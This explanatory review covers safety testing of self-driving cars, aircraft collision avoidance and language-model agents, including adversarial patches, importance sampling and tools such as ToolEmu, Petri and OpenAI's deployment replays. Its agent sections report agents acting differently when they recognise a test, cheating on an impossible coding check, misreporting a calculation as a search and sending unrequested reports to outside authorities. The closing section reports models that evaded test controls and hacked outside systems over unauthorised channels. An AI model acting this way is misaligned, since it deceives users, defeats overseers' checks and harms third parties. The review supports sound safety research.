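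These rules can also overrule the network when it is right. Wong and colleagues cite earlier research in which GPS rules caused errors in ordinary driving. For example, a car that has to swerve around an obstacle might steer back towards its route too early. A map of known stop signs could offer a similar check on braking, but it wouldn't include a sign that road workers had put up that morning.

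Another option is to run several detectors, since a patch that fools one may not fool the others. *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) generates slightly different versions of a detector while the car drives, so that an attacker can't know which ones the car will use. On a small onboard computer, running ten versions reduced the processing rate from 66.9 to 5.4 frames per second. At the lower rate, a car going 30 mph travels 2.5 metres between frames. If its tracker needs four detections in a row, the car covers about 7.5 metres between the first and the fourth, which is half its braking distance.

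To save time, Wu and colleagues designed a second mode that normally runs one detector and adds the others when a tracked object suddenly disappears. This seems to work only if that detector finds the sign at least briefly, because otherwise the system has no tracked sign to lose. Accepting less confident detections would also recover some hidden signs, but they note that it would add false alarms. They tested the defence in closed loop at a simulated stop sign and report that it ran fast enough for the car to stop safely.

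No defence of this kind helps when the patch hides nearly the whole sign. In trials with a real test car, *RACF* (2026) found that every attack succeeded when the patch covered at least 90% of the sign. At that point, the attacker could simply cover the whole sign instead. The trials counted late braking as a failure even if the car eventually stopped, which is a stricter specification than Wang and colleagues used.

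### Platforms that combine simulated and real cars

Testing each combination of attack, detector and braking system separately takes a lot of work, and several groups have built general platforms for it. *MetAdv* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) connects the CARLA driving simulator to physical vehicles. Testers can run the driving software alone, then on car hardware, and finally in a vehicle, while CARLA simulates the dangerous situation. The platform includes 23 attacks that change sensor data and ten that change the appearance of objects. It supports the Apollo and openpilot driving systems, two laboratory vehicles and five commercial ones.

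MetAdv can also change the traffic around the car. A language model picks a road user whose behaviour could endanger the car, and the program adds other vehicles to make a collision more likely. *VP-AutoTest* (2025), which also mixes virtual and physical vehicles, makes the surrounding traffic more aggressive when the tested car is driving safely.

The most unusual part of MetAdv is that it includes the driver. It records the driver's eye movements, brain activity and takeovers, and Liu and colleagues suggest comparing how often drivers take over to judge a system's safety. The Tempe crash shows why the driver belongs in the test, but takeovers are hard to interpret. A nervous driver takes over before the car can recover, while a driver who trusts the car too much may not take over at all. A takeover also ends the run before anyone can see whether the car would have failed.

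The short paper on MetAdv describes the platform without reporting failure rates, so it doesn't yet show whether tests with real vehicles would change the conclusions from simulation. To show that, a platform would have to run the same attacks in each setting and report the detector's errors separately from the car's failures. *Dynamic Deception* (2026) separates the two in simulated tests with pedestrians whose clothing imitates a stop sign. It counts how often the driving model detects a stop sign in individual frames and records whether the car comes to a complete stop in each of ten runs.

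## Estimating crash rates from adversarial highway tests

A search for failures can show that a car crashes when another driver cuts in too closely, but not how often the car would crash on ordinary roads, because the search is designed to pick situations that are rare there. A 5% crash rate in these tests mostly reflects how good the search is at finding crashes.

To turn test results into a crash rate, a tester needs the *deployment distribution*, the probability of each situation in the place where the system will operate. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives the example of a system that detects people on railway tracks with a sensitivity of 99.9999%, meaning that it misses at most one person in a million in its expected operating environment. The same system could have a very different sensitivity on a test set full of foggy nights.

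### What a run without failures shows

The simplest method is to draw tests at random from the deployment distribution and count the failures. With a good system there may be none. If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance that all n tests pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result is the one at which it would happen only 5% of the time:

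(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 tests without a failure, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. (The intervals for the GoMentum and stop-sign runs left 2.5% at each end, which gives a slightly higher limit of about 3.7/n.)

American drivers crash about 1.9 times per million miles, so an automated car would need to drive about 1.6 million miles without a crash to show that it crashes no more often. For an event that happens once in 100 million miles, it would need to drive 300 million miles without one. Strictly speaking, the count starts again whenever the developer changes the software.

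The rule also applies only to the conditions tested. In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) ran 400 random simulations of an aircraft taxiing by camera under four types of cloud. The aircraft was within about a metre of the centreline after 20 seconds in every run. The rule puts the failure rate below 0.75% in those conditions, but real taxiways also have skid marks and reflective puddles.

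Some developers divide driving into categories, such as merging or turning left, and run the same number of tests in each. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) calculates when this works better than simply driving. Suppose there are ten categories and the car fails in only one. Equal testing devotes 10% of the tests to that category, which is better than simply driving if the category makes up 1% of real driving, but worse if it makes up half.

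### Weighting each crash

*Importance sampling* lets a tester concentrate on dangerous situations and still estimate the ordinary crash rate. Let P(x) be the probability of situation x in deployment, and c(x) the probability that the car crashes in it. The crash rate is

p = sum over all x of P(x) · c(x)

Now suppose the tester draws situations with different probabilities q(x). Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

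p = sum over all x of q(x) · [P(x) / q(x)] · c(x)

This is an average over tests drawn with q, in which each crash counts as P(x)/q(x) crashes. That ratio is the *weight*.

If a condition occurs once in 100,000 drives and causes a crash half the time, the true rate is 5 crashes per million drives. A tester who includes the condition in one in ten tests gives each crash a weight of 0.00001/0.1, or 0.0001. In 1,000 tests, the condition occurs about 100 times and causes about 50 crashes. With this weight, they count as 0.005 crashes, and dividing by 1,000 tests gives 5 per million.

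With about 50 crashes, the estimate has a standard error of roughly 14%. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) explain in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* that unweighted sampling needs about 1/(pε²) tests to estimate a crash probability p with a relative error of ε. Reaching the same 14% error here would take about ten million unweighted tests, which would also contain about 50 crashes.

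A perfect choice of q would produce only crashes, in proportion to their natural probabilities. Every weight would then equal p, so a single test would give p exactly. But choosing this q requires already knowing p, so practical methods only try to approximate it.

### Traffic that turns hostile at critical moments

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues applied importance sampling to whole drives in traffic. They built a model of ordinary traffic from two large datasets of driving recorded in Michigan. Every tenth of a second, the model assigns a probability to each of 33 manoeuvres that each surrounding vehicle could make: 31 levels of braking or acceleration and a lane change to either side.

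In the adversarial version, nearly all vehicles still follow this model. At critical moments, a neural network raises the probability that the most dangerous nearby vehicle makes a hostile manoeuvre. Suppose a driver would naturally cut in one time in 10,000, and the network raises this to one in ten. If the vehicle cuts in, the weight of the whole drive is multiplied by 0.0001/0.1, or 0.001. If it doesn't, the weight is multiplied by 0.9999/0.9, or about 1.11. The weight doesn't change at moments when every vehicle follows the model.

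Feng and colleagues trained the network by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. Crashes are so rare that most moments in traffic are useless for this training. The researchers therefore kept only moments when a crash could plausibly follow within about a second, and called the method *dense* reinforcement learning. In a preliminary experiment that aimed only to cause crashes, this filtering removed 99.3% of the time steps. The network trained on the remaining steps learned to cause crashes, while one trained on all of them did not.

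Estimating a rate requires a different reward, because a few crashes with large weights can make the estimate unstable. The researchers penalised each crash according to its weight. However, a network that generated its own training data could escape the penalties by avoiding crashes that were hard to estimate, and the resulting tests underestimated the crash rate. To prevent this, they collected all the training data with a fixed adversary, which made its hostile manoeuvre with a probability of 1%.

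The table shows how many tests they needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, at 90% confidence:

| Setting | Ordinary traffic | Adversarial traffic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
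| Real car, highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car, urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

These figures leave out the cost of training the adversary, which used 500 processor cores.

### Checking the estimate

To check the weighting, the researchers also simulated 234 million drives of 400 metres in ordinary traffic. The car crashed in 0.0000158% of them, or about 37 drives. It crashed in 0.321% of 3.15 million drives with adversarial traffic, or about 10,000 drives. After weighting, the crash rates agreed within the precision of the tests, overall and for each type of crash.

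The average crash had a weight of only about 0.00005, so a serious mistake in the weights would probably have shown up. But the check is less precise than you might expect from millions of drives, because a count of 37 crashes is compatible with a true rate from 30% lower to 38% higher. The counts for individual crash types are even smaller.

The same figures show how many extra tests uneven weights require. With equal weights, about 30 crashes are enough for an estimate within 30%, which takes about 9,400 tests at a crash rate of 0.321%. Feng and colleagues needed 91,000 on average, so uneven weights accounted for about nine-tenths of their tests.

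In the track tests, a Lincoln MKZ running Autoware drove on real roads while a traffic simulator controlled virtual vehicles around it. The simulator sent their positions to the car by radio, so the car's perception software didn't have to detect them. The tests therefore covered planning and control, but not the kind of detection error that changed the outcome in Tempe.

The traffic on the track was also simpler. Even with adversarial vehicles, the full traffic model would have required around 10,000 laps, so the researchers replaced it with a modified version of two standard driving models. The resulting crash rates therefore apply to the car in that simplified traffic. Nobody could drive the 25 million ordinary laps needed to check them, and the agreement found in simulation may not hold on the track.

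### An earlier estimate with camera pictures

O'Kelly and colleagues tested a driving network that received rendered camera pictures, so their estimate included perception. They simulated six vehicles on a 2-kilometre stretch of Interstate 80 in California. The network under test drove one, and networks trained to imitate recorded drivers controlled the other five. The researchers adjusted the vehicles' starting positions, speeds and driving styles using cross-entropy sampling, the method used to learn TaxiNet's failures, but this time they applied weights to correct for the adjustment.

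Adversarial sampling produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as ordinary sampling. The researchers defined these events by the shortest time to collision during the drive. For a second driving program, which used lidar instead of a camera, they also ran 1.3 million ordinary tests as a benchmark. These are the estimated rates per million drives, with standard errors:

| Time to collision at most | Ordinary, 1.3 million tests | Adversarial, 100,000 tests | Ordinary, 100,000 tests |
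|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 s | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 19.8 ± 8.9 | 20 ± 14.1 |
| 0.15 s | 80.6 ± 7.9 | 66.1 ± 15 | 100 ± 31.6 |
| 0.19 s | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,080 ± 95 | 1,320 ± 115 |
| 0.20 s | 1,860 ± 38 | 1,640 ± 140 | 1,850 ± 136 |

Adversarial sampling helped most with the rarer events and made no difference at 0.20 seconds. Crashes were much rarer in Feng and colleagues' study, which is one reason not to compare its factor of about 2,000 directly with the factor of 2 to 20.

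The adversarial estimates are also suspiciously low. Three of the four are below the benchmark, and the gap at the 0.19-second threshold is about 2.5 standard errors. For the network with camera pictures, all four adversarial estimates were below the ordinary ones, in one case by more than half. An adversary that missed some kinds of failure would produce this pattern, although the estimates at the four thresholds come from the same tests and so aren't independent evidence.

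Weights become harder to control as the number of adjusted quantities grows. O'Kelly and colleagues adjusted about 500, including 404 numbers inside the network that controlled the other drivers. If an adversary shifts each of 404 independent, normally distributed quantities by δ standard deviations, the average squared weight is e^(404δ²), compared with 1 when all weights are equal. That is about 57 for a shift of 0.1 and about 10 million for a shift of 0.2. Any shift that doesn't make danger more likely only adds noise. O'Kelly and colleagues therefore restricted how far the adversary could move these numbers, which also limited what it could find. Feng and colleagues reduced the problem by changing one vehicle's behaviour at a time, and only at critical moments.

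### Errors in the traffic model

An error in the deployment distribution carries over into the estimate. If the condition in the worked example actually occurs once in 20,000 drives instead of once in 100,000, the true crash rate is 25 in a million, but the tester still reports 5 in a million. Running more tests narrows the interval around the wrong number but doesn't correct it. Feng and colleagues' check can't reveal such an error, because both sets of simulations used the same traffic model.

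In simulation, the car crashed about 0.64 times per million miles, a third of the study's figure for American drivers. This doesn't show that the car was three times as safe, because the study mainly varied the movements of other vehicles and the shape of the road, and left weather and other conditions to later work.

Recorded driving also contains very few crashes, so a model trained on it may get their frequency wrong. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) tries to correct this with crash statistics. It gives simulated drivers a probability of making each of several human errors, then adjusts these probabilities until each type of crash is about as common in the simulation as in reality. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) looks up real crashes that resemble the current scene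 and uses them to guide the simulated road users. Both approaches tie the simulation to real crashes, but records of how people crash with one another may be a poor guide to how they behave around an automated car that brakes unexpectedly.

### Failures that the adversary misses

Importance sampling works only if q(x) is above zero for every situation where a crash can happen. If the adversary never produces some kind of crash, the estimate omits that kind.

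A very small q(x) causes almost as much trouble. Suppose a certain crash happens naturally once in a million drives, but the adversarial traffic produces it only once in 10 million tests. Its weight is 10. In 100,000 tests, there is a 99% chance that it never appears and the estimate is too low. In the other 1% of cases, a single crash adds 10/100,000 to the estimate, which is 100 times its true contribution. The estimate is correct on average, but almost every tester gets one that is too low. The confidence interval doesn't account for the missing crash, because the tester calculates it from the crashes that did appear.

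Feng and colleagues kept the network's probability of choosing a hostile manoeuvre between 0.1% and 99.9%, so natural behaviour remained possible. But when that probability is 99.9% and the vehicle behaves naturally anyway, the weight grows by a factor of about 1,000. The adversary also controls only one vehicle at a time, so a crash in which two drivers make dangerous moves at the same moment requires at least one of those moves to happen naturally.

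*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) protects against extreme weights by drawing tests from a mixture of the ordinary distribution and one that concentrates on failures. If half of the tests come from the ordinary distribution, q(x) is at least half of P(x), so no weight P(x)/q(x) can exceed 2. The paper applies this method to an adaptive cruise control and a small four-rotor aircraft.

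Even this doesn't reveal undiscovered kinds of failure. If 50,000 of 100,000 tests come from ordinary traffic and a certain failure never appears in those 50,000, its rate could still be as high as 60 in a million under the 3/n rule. An estimate of 5 in a million is therefore believable only if the adversary has found every common kind of failure.

### Searching for the most likely failure

*Adaptive stress testing* also uses the probabilities of situations, but it searches for the most likely way to fail instead of estimating a total rate. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that a tester can almost always cause a crash by having an oncoming car swerve at the last moment. Engineers learn little from such a crash, so the researchers designed their method to favor failures that need fewer improbable events.

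At each step, a search program picks a disturbance, such as a turn by another aircraft, and receives a reward:

- the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, at every step;
- zero or a fixed bonus, if the run ends in a failure;
- minus the closest distance to a failure, if the run ends without one.

Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so among runs that fail, the most probable one gets the highest total. The program can use the distance, much like a robustness value, to identify which safe runs came close to failing.

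Lee and colleagues used *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of possible choices by repeatedly following a promising or little-explored branch, adding a new choice at the end, completing the run at random and updating the scores along the branch. The program had no access to the simulator's internal state. It chose only the seeds for the simulator's random numbers, and returned to an earlier point by replaying the same seeds.

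Researchers tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. An adversarial search found near collisions, in which aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, in 18 of 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft. With three aircraft, it found near collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. Ordinary random simulation with the same computing time found none in the two-aircraft encounters.

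The 18% is the share of searches that succeeded, not a crash rate. A later prototype had a near collision in only 0.017% of nearly 6 million ordinary simulated encounters. The probabilities that the search assigns to individual paths don't give a failure rate either. The most likely failure path might have a probability of one in a million, while 10,000 variants of another failure, each with a probability of one in 100 million, are together 100 times as likely.

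In some of the failures, the aircraft crossed altitudes during the five seconds before a pilot reacted, so the instruction to climb or descend brought them closer together. In others, three aircraft exchanged conflicting messages in pairs and all received the same instruction, so the instruction did not separate them vertically. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

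A variant of the method runs two systems side by side and looks for cases in which only one fails. Starting from 2,700 encounters, it found ten in which aircraft nearly collided when using ACAS X but not when using its predecessor, TCAS. The reverse search found 22. This favours ACAS X, though the counts also depend on how well the search works for each system.

### Small changes to the camera's pictures

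Julian and colleagues applied adaptive stress testing to their taxiing aircraft, which took one picture per second and reduced it to 8 × 16 grey pixels. They used a verification program to find the change within a limit δ that altered the steering most. The search then had to choose only the direction and size of the disturbance at each step, rather than a change for each of the 128 pixels, which would have made it enormous.

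With pixel values from 0 to 1, the search found no failure at a limit of 0.027 on pixel changes, but at 0.028 it found changes that steered the aircraft more than 10 metres off the centreline in 26 steps. At 0.035, it found changes that turned the aircraft right, then sharply left and off the taxiway, although always steering the same way did not cause a failure. Random pixel changes of the same size never moved the aircraft more than 5 metres.

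The pictures also suggested that the network was easiest to mislead when the aircraft crossed the centreline between two painted dashes. When the researchers repeated the disturbances from different starting points, only the aircraft that crossed in a gap reached the edge. Engineers can use this finding, for instance by adding training pictures taken between dashes.

The likelihoods are less convincing. Julian and colleagues assumed that small pixel changes are more likely than large ones and that each second's change is independent. A skid mark violates both assumptions. The search also missed likelier failures. It had earlier found a 21-step failure with a log-likelihood of −148. When they expanded the search's options from two sizes and directions of disturbance to six, it returned a 46-step failure at −250, even though every disturbance used in the earlier failure was still available.

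Better search algorithms can help with this problem. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that deep reinforcement learning found likelier failures than tree search, and did so more efficiently. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) applies adaptive stress testing to the software that predicts an airliner's path, and *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes it for ships' control systems.

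### Use in practice

Tsinghua University quotes Feng as saying that research such as the work on dense reinforcement learning will be critical for manufacturers, governments and insurers. These are the users he hopes for, and the quote doesn't show that any of them rely on the method.

Adaptive stress testing had a more direct role in aviation. Lee and colleagues belonged to the team that validated ACAS X for the US Federal Aviation Administration, and they reported the failures they found to its developers while the system was still under development. In September 2018, RTCA, an American aviation standards body, accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS. The evidence that ACAS X was safer overall than TCAS came from much larger sets of simulated encounters. In one set of 75 million, it had 17% fewer near collisions.

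## Language-model agents tested in simulated deployments

A physics simulator can calculate how a car brakes, but not what happens when an assistant reorganises somebody's files. The assistant's requirements are also hard to write as inequalities. For example, "Don't delete anything the user still needs" is a reasonable specification, but no formula gives it a robustness value.

The component in these assistants is a *language model*, a neural network that produces text. Software around the model looks in its text for *tool calls*, commands such as "search the mailbox for invoices", then runs them and returns the results to the model. A language model that works through a task in this way is an *agent*. The system also includes the tools, the agent's permissions and anyone who must approve its actions.

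Testers use one language model to generate the results of the agent's tool calls and another to judge from the *transcript*, the record of the run, whether the agent broke the requirement.

### A model in place of the tools

Ruan, Dong and colleagues introduced ToolEmu, an early version of this method, in *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (2023). The tester describes the deployment by listing its tools and stating what each one does, what information it needs and what it returns. When the agent calls a tool, a language model called the *emulator* reads the list and the earlier calls, then writes a plausible result. The tester doesn't have to program the tools, and the agent can't damage real files or bank accounts.

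An adversarial version of the emulator also receives a description of what could go wrong and generates circumstances in which a careless action would do harm, much as a falsification program moves a parked car to a position where braking will fail. A third model evaluates the transcript.

Ruan and colleagues wrote 144 test cases for 36 toolkits (groups of related tools). By the judge's count, even the safest agent failed 23.9% of the time. People who checked the failures ToolEmu reported considered 68.8% of them valid failures that could happen with real tools. If that share held for the safest agent, its failure rate would drop to about 16%, before adding any failures the judge missed. Neither figure estimates how often an agent fails in everyday use, because the researchers chose tools that could do serious damage.

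### An unclear request to delete files

In an invented example, a user writes, "My laptop is nearly full, please delete the old files I don't need." The agent can list folders and delete files permanently. The user doesn't say what counts as old or how to tell which files are needed. Under the specification, the agent must not delete the only copy of a personal document unless the user has named it or confirmed the deletion.

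The agent lists the folders, and the emulator has to invent their contents. An ordinary emulator might produce installers and temporary files. The adversarial one adds scanned tax records that nobody has opened for three years. The outcome depends on both the agent and the contents:

| What the agent does | What the folders contain | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes everything unopened for a year | Installers and temporary files | Benign error |
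| Deletes everything unopened for a year | Tax records, with a backup | Benign error |
| Deletes everything unopened for a year | Tax records, only copy | System-level failure |
| Lists the old files and asks which to delete | Tax records, only copy | No error |
| Refuses to delete anything | Tax records, only copy | Meets the rule, but the laptop is still full |

The agent makes the same mistake in the first three rows, but the mistake causes harm only in the third. In the last row, the agent avoids harm but isn't helpful, like the car that never leaves the garage, so ToolEmu also scores helpfulness.

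A developer could train the model to ask before deleting, or replace permanent deletion with a recycle bin, which makes the mistake recoverable without changing the model. The test also depends on the emulator's consistency. If the emulator lists a backup at one step and omits it two steps later, the judge may report a loss that could not have happened.

### Petri's auditor and target

*Petri* (2025), an open-source testing tool from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude language models, gives the simulating model a larger role. A tester writes a *seed instruction*, a short description of a situation and the behaviour to look for. A model called the *auditor* then writes the agent's standing instructions, invents its tools, and simulates the user and the tools' responses. It can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else, as the tree search for near collisions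 between aircraft did. A judge scores each transcript on 36 scales, such as deception of the user.

Petri's first trial covered 14 models and 111 seed instructions. Five models took turns as auditor and as judge, which gave 555 transcripts and 2,775 sets of scores for each model under test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 roughly tied for the safest results. Anthropic warns against reading much into the absolute scores, because they depend on how many seed instructions invite a given behaviour. A crash rate measured in adversarial traffic also depends on the choice of tests, but it can be corrected with importance weights, which Petri lacks.

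In one set of experiments, agents' behavior depended on the system around them. The auditor placed agents in fictional companies, gave them routine work and hid evidence of wrongdoing among the documents. Agents told to act on their own sometimes sent reports to outside authorities, while those expected to report to a person usually told that person instead. Some agents tried to report a company even when the documents explicitly described its conduct as harmless, such as releasing clean water into the ocean. A developer who wants to prevent false accusations could therefore change the agent's role or remove its access to outside email, in addition to retraining the model.

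### Judges that disagree

Unlike a programmed check of the distance between two cars, a judge model can give different scores to the same transcript. When Anthropic had a judge score the same transcripts twice, the two sets of scores typically had a correlation of only 0.75 to 0.85. OpenAI's GPT-5 rated three OpenAI models as less misaligned than other judges did, but agreed more closely with those judges about the other models. Another judge, o4-mini, tended to give either the lowest or the highest score and underrated worrying transcripts. Averaging over several judges reduces such biases but can't remove a mistake that they all make.

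Even a fairly accurate judge can produce mostly false alarms if failures are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 transcripts contain a failure, and the judge catches nine of them but also flags 5% of the other 990. It will flag about 59 transcripts, only nine of which contain a failure.

Anthropic's judge must pick out relevant passages before writing a summary, which led to fewer invented details. Anthropic still recommends that people read a sample of transcripts. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports similar experience at Microsoft. Model judges worked well for simple tasks such as spotting hate speech, but were less reliable in medicine and cybersecurity, where the team consulted human specialists.

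### Models that recognise a test

An agent may behave better in a test than in real use if its input contains signs of a test. OpenAI notes that this has already affected some evaluations. Petri's early transcripts contained many such signs. Some messages were dated before the tested model's training data ended. The auditor also wrote unlike a human user, using the word "curious" 233 times as often as it appears in real chats.

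Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a second model that checks each of the auditor's messages and sends it back for revision if it seems unrealistic. The researchers also rewrote the seed instructions. Together, the two changes reduced the rate at which the tested Claude models mentioned being in a test by a median of 47.3%.

As a side effect of the changes, several models took fewer drastic actions that nobody had asked for. The researchers read the transcripts and found that some agents had missed the opportunity for such actions, because it now came later and among more ordinary material. When an agent misses the opportunity, a low score is not evidence that it is safe.

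Real material can also make a test more convincing. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave Petri's auditor real instructions, tool definitions and program code. They then showed a judge pairs of transcripts, one from a test and one from real use, and asked which was real. The judge mistook the test for real use in 4.6% of pairs with the ordinary auditor and in 32.8% with the real material. A judge that couldn't tell them apart would be wrong in 50% of pairs.

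In the tests, a coding agent was told to repair a program so that it passed an impossible check, without altering the check. Making the tests more realistic did not significantly change how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated. This is mildly reassuring about the older tests, but a model might change its behaviour only when it has almost conclusive evidence that it is, or is not, being tested.

Adding real material to a test doesn't help if the scenario is suspicious. In a scenario where an agent could prevent its own shutdown, adding this material left the realism score near zero. Rewriting the scenario raised the score to 15.0%, and then adding the material raised it to 19.3%. The judge also mistook some real conversations for tests, especially those with harmful requests. Part of the suspicion seen in tests would therefore also occur in real use, and removing all of it could make a test less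 representative.

A later add-on to Petri, called Dish, runs the model inside its *scaffold*, the software that supplies its instructions and tools in real use. *Improving audit realism with inference time compute* reports that Dish, combined with repeated criticism and revision of the auditor's messages, tripled the realism score. In May 2026, Anthropic transferred Petri to Meridian Labs, an independent non-profit organisation, according to *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026). In *Petri Dish*, Meridian Labs recommends Dish for realistic assessments of coding agents and the original Petri for testing a specific hypothesis.

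### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI avoids most invented scenarios by starting from real ones. Williams, Raymond and Carroll wrote about these production-based evaluations in December 2025, and Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, give a fuller account. The method has four steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this use of their data, and remove identifying information.
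2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. Have the new, unreleased model write the next reply.
4. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and have a judge count the known kinds.

After the release, the researchers repeat the count on real conversations to check the forecast. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

The replayed conversations gave the model few signs that it was being tested. The table shows results for GPT-5.2, including those from two groups of conventional tests. One group tests for *scheming*, the covert pursuit of goals that the developers didn't intend, and the other for *reward hacking*, getting a good score without doing the task properly.

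| Transcripts | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |

The method would also have found the only new kind of misalignment OpenAI knew of in this period. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues call this *calculator hacking* and classify it as reward hacking. The sum may well be correct, so the behaviour would be benign under a specification that covered only wrong answers. It is a failure if the system must also tell users truthfully where its answers come from.

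The researchers made this discovery in hindsight, by replaying conversations from before the release. It also involves only one, fairly common behaviour, so it doesn't show how many rarer ones the search would miss.

### How good the forecasts were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports forecasts of the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4. The researchers registered their predictions in advance. After the release, they improved the simulation and registered new predictions before looking at the results. Across the releases they studied, forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5.

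Overall, the simulation did only about as well as a simpler forecast that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. OpenAI emphasises the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the simulation was closer for eight of them. But nobody knows before a release which rates will change, and choosing those categories afterwards guarantees that a forecast of no change does badly on them.

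The simulation has a clearer advantage over OpenAI's usual test prompts, which come from conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of the 13 large changes that both methods could forecast, while the prompts correctly predicted seven.

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. To find the cause, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's conversations with GPT-5.4, so that any difference had to come from the simulation. The GoMentum team similarly simulated runs that had already taken place on the track. The largest errors came mostly from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect they generated the replies with different software from the kind ChatGPT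 uses, and have since corrected this.

Agreement between forecast and result doesn't prove that either is right, because both depend on the same judge. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, it adds 10 cases per 100,000 to each count. For a behaviour that never occurs, the forecast and the result would then both be 10 per 100,000, and the forecast would appear accurate.

The replays also stop after one reply, so they can miss errors that build up, as offline tests of steering networks can. Williams and colleagues say that simulating more exchanges didn't noticeably improve their estimates in early experiments, but those estimates concern misbehaviour that a judge can identify in a single reply.

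OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If an agent destroys a company's records once in ten million conversations, a million replays have about a 10% chance of including a case. Williams and colleagues suggest a form of importance sampling for failures this rare.

Researchers outside the company can't use its private conversations. When Williams and colleagues instead used WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. That is still accurate enough for a rough outside check on chat models, though not necessarily on agents.

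### Realistic tools without real damage

Replaying an agent's work is harder, because one task can involve hundreds of tool calls. The files and websites may have changed since the original run. Letting an untested model act on live systems could also cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had a language model play the tools, as in ToolEmu, and tested it on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own employees. They gave this model much more to work with:

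- the original run, including any temporary breakdowns of the tools;
- a copy of the program code as it was at the time, in which it could run commands that needed no network;
- a database of earlier tool calls and their results;
- read-only access to network services.

Without these aids, GPT-5.4 mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time when it compared the two. With all of them, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A stronger model might still find differences.

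Connecting a simulation to real systems can make it more realistic, but it can also weaken the simulation's isolation. For example, read-only access prevents an agent from changing an outside database, but the agent can still send confidential text outside the company in a search request.

### Agents that got out of a test

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models, the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible, and the models were running with reduced safeguards. They exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure and used unauthorised channels to communicate, contrary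 to the goals of their assigned tasks.

The test environment had become part of the system, and its weaknesses helped the models harm an outside organisation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of test environments. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, for an independent analysis. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI limited this analysis to events from 7 to 13 July, so it can't establish why the company missed signs from earlier weeks.

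In its technical report, OpenAI concludes that the guardrails it uses in its products would have detected the incident as unsafe. If so, the test left out a protection that the deployed system has. Testers may have good reason to switch off safeguards, such as learning what a model can do without them, but they then need stronger barriers around the test. OpenAI also reached this conclusion about its own guardrails after the event, and even if they had detected the attack, they might not have stopped it in time.

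Most of OpenAI's planned fixes are to the systems around the model. They include tighter limits on network access, sandboxes for running programs, regular security tests of the infrastructure and closer monitoring. OpenAI also plans changes to training.

Developers can also build new tests from incidents. After problems with a model designed for long tasks, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built adversarial evaluations from the failures it observed. It reports that improving the model's results on these tests led to safer behaviour in actual use. OpenAI also changed its monitoring to follow the whole sequence of actions, because a series of permitted steps can lead to a forbidden result.

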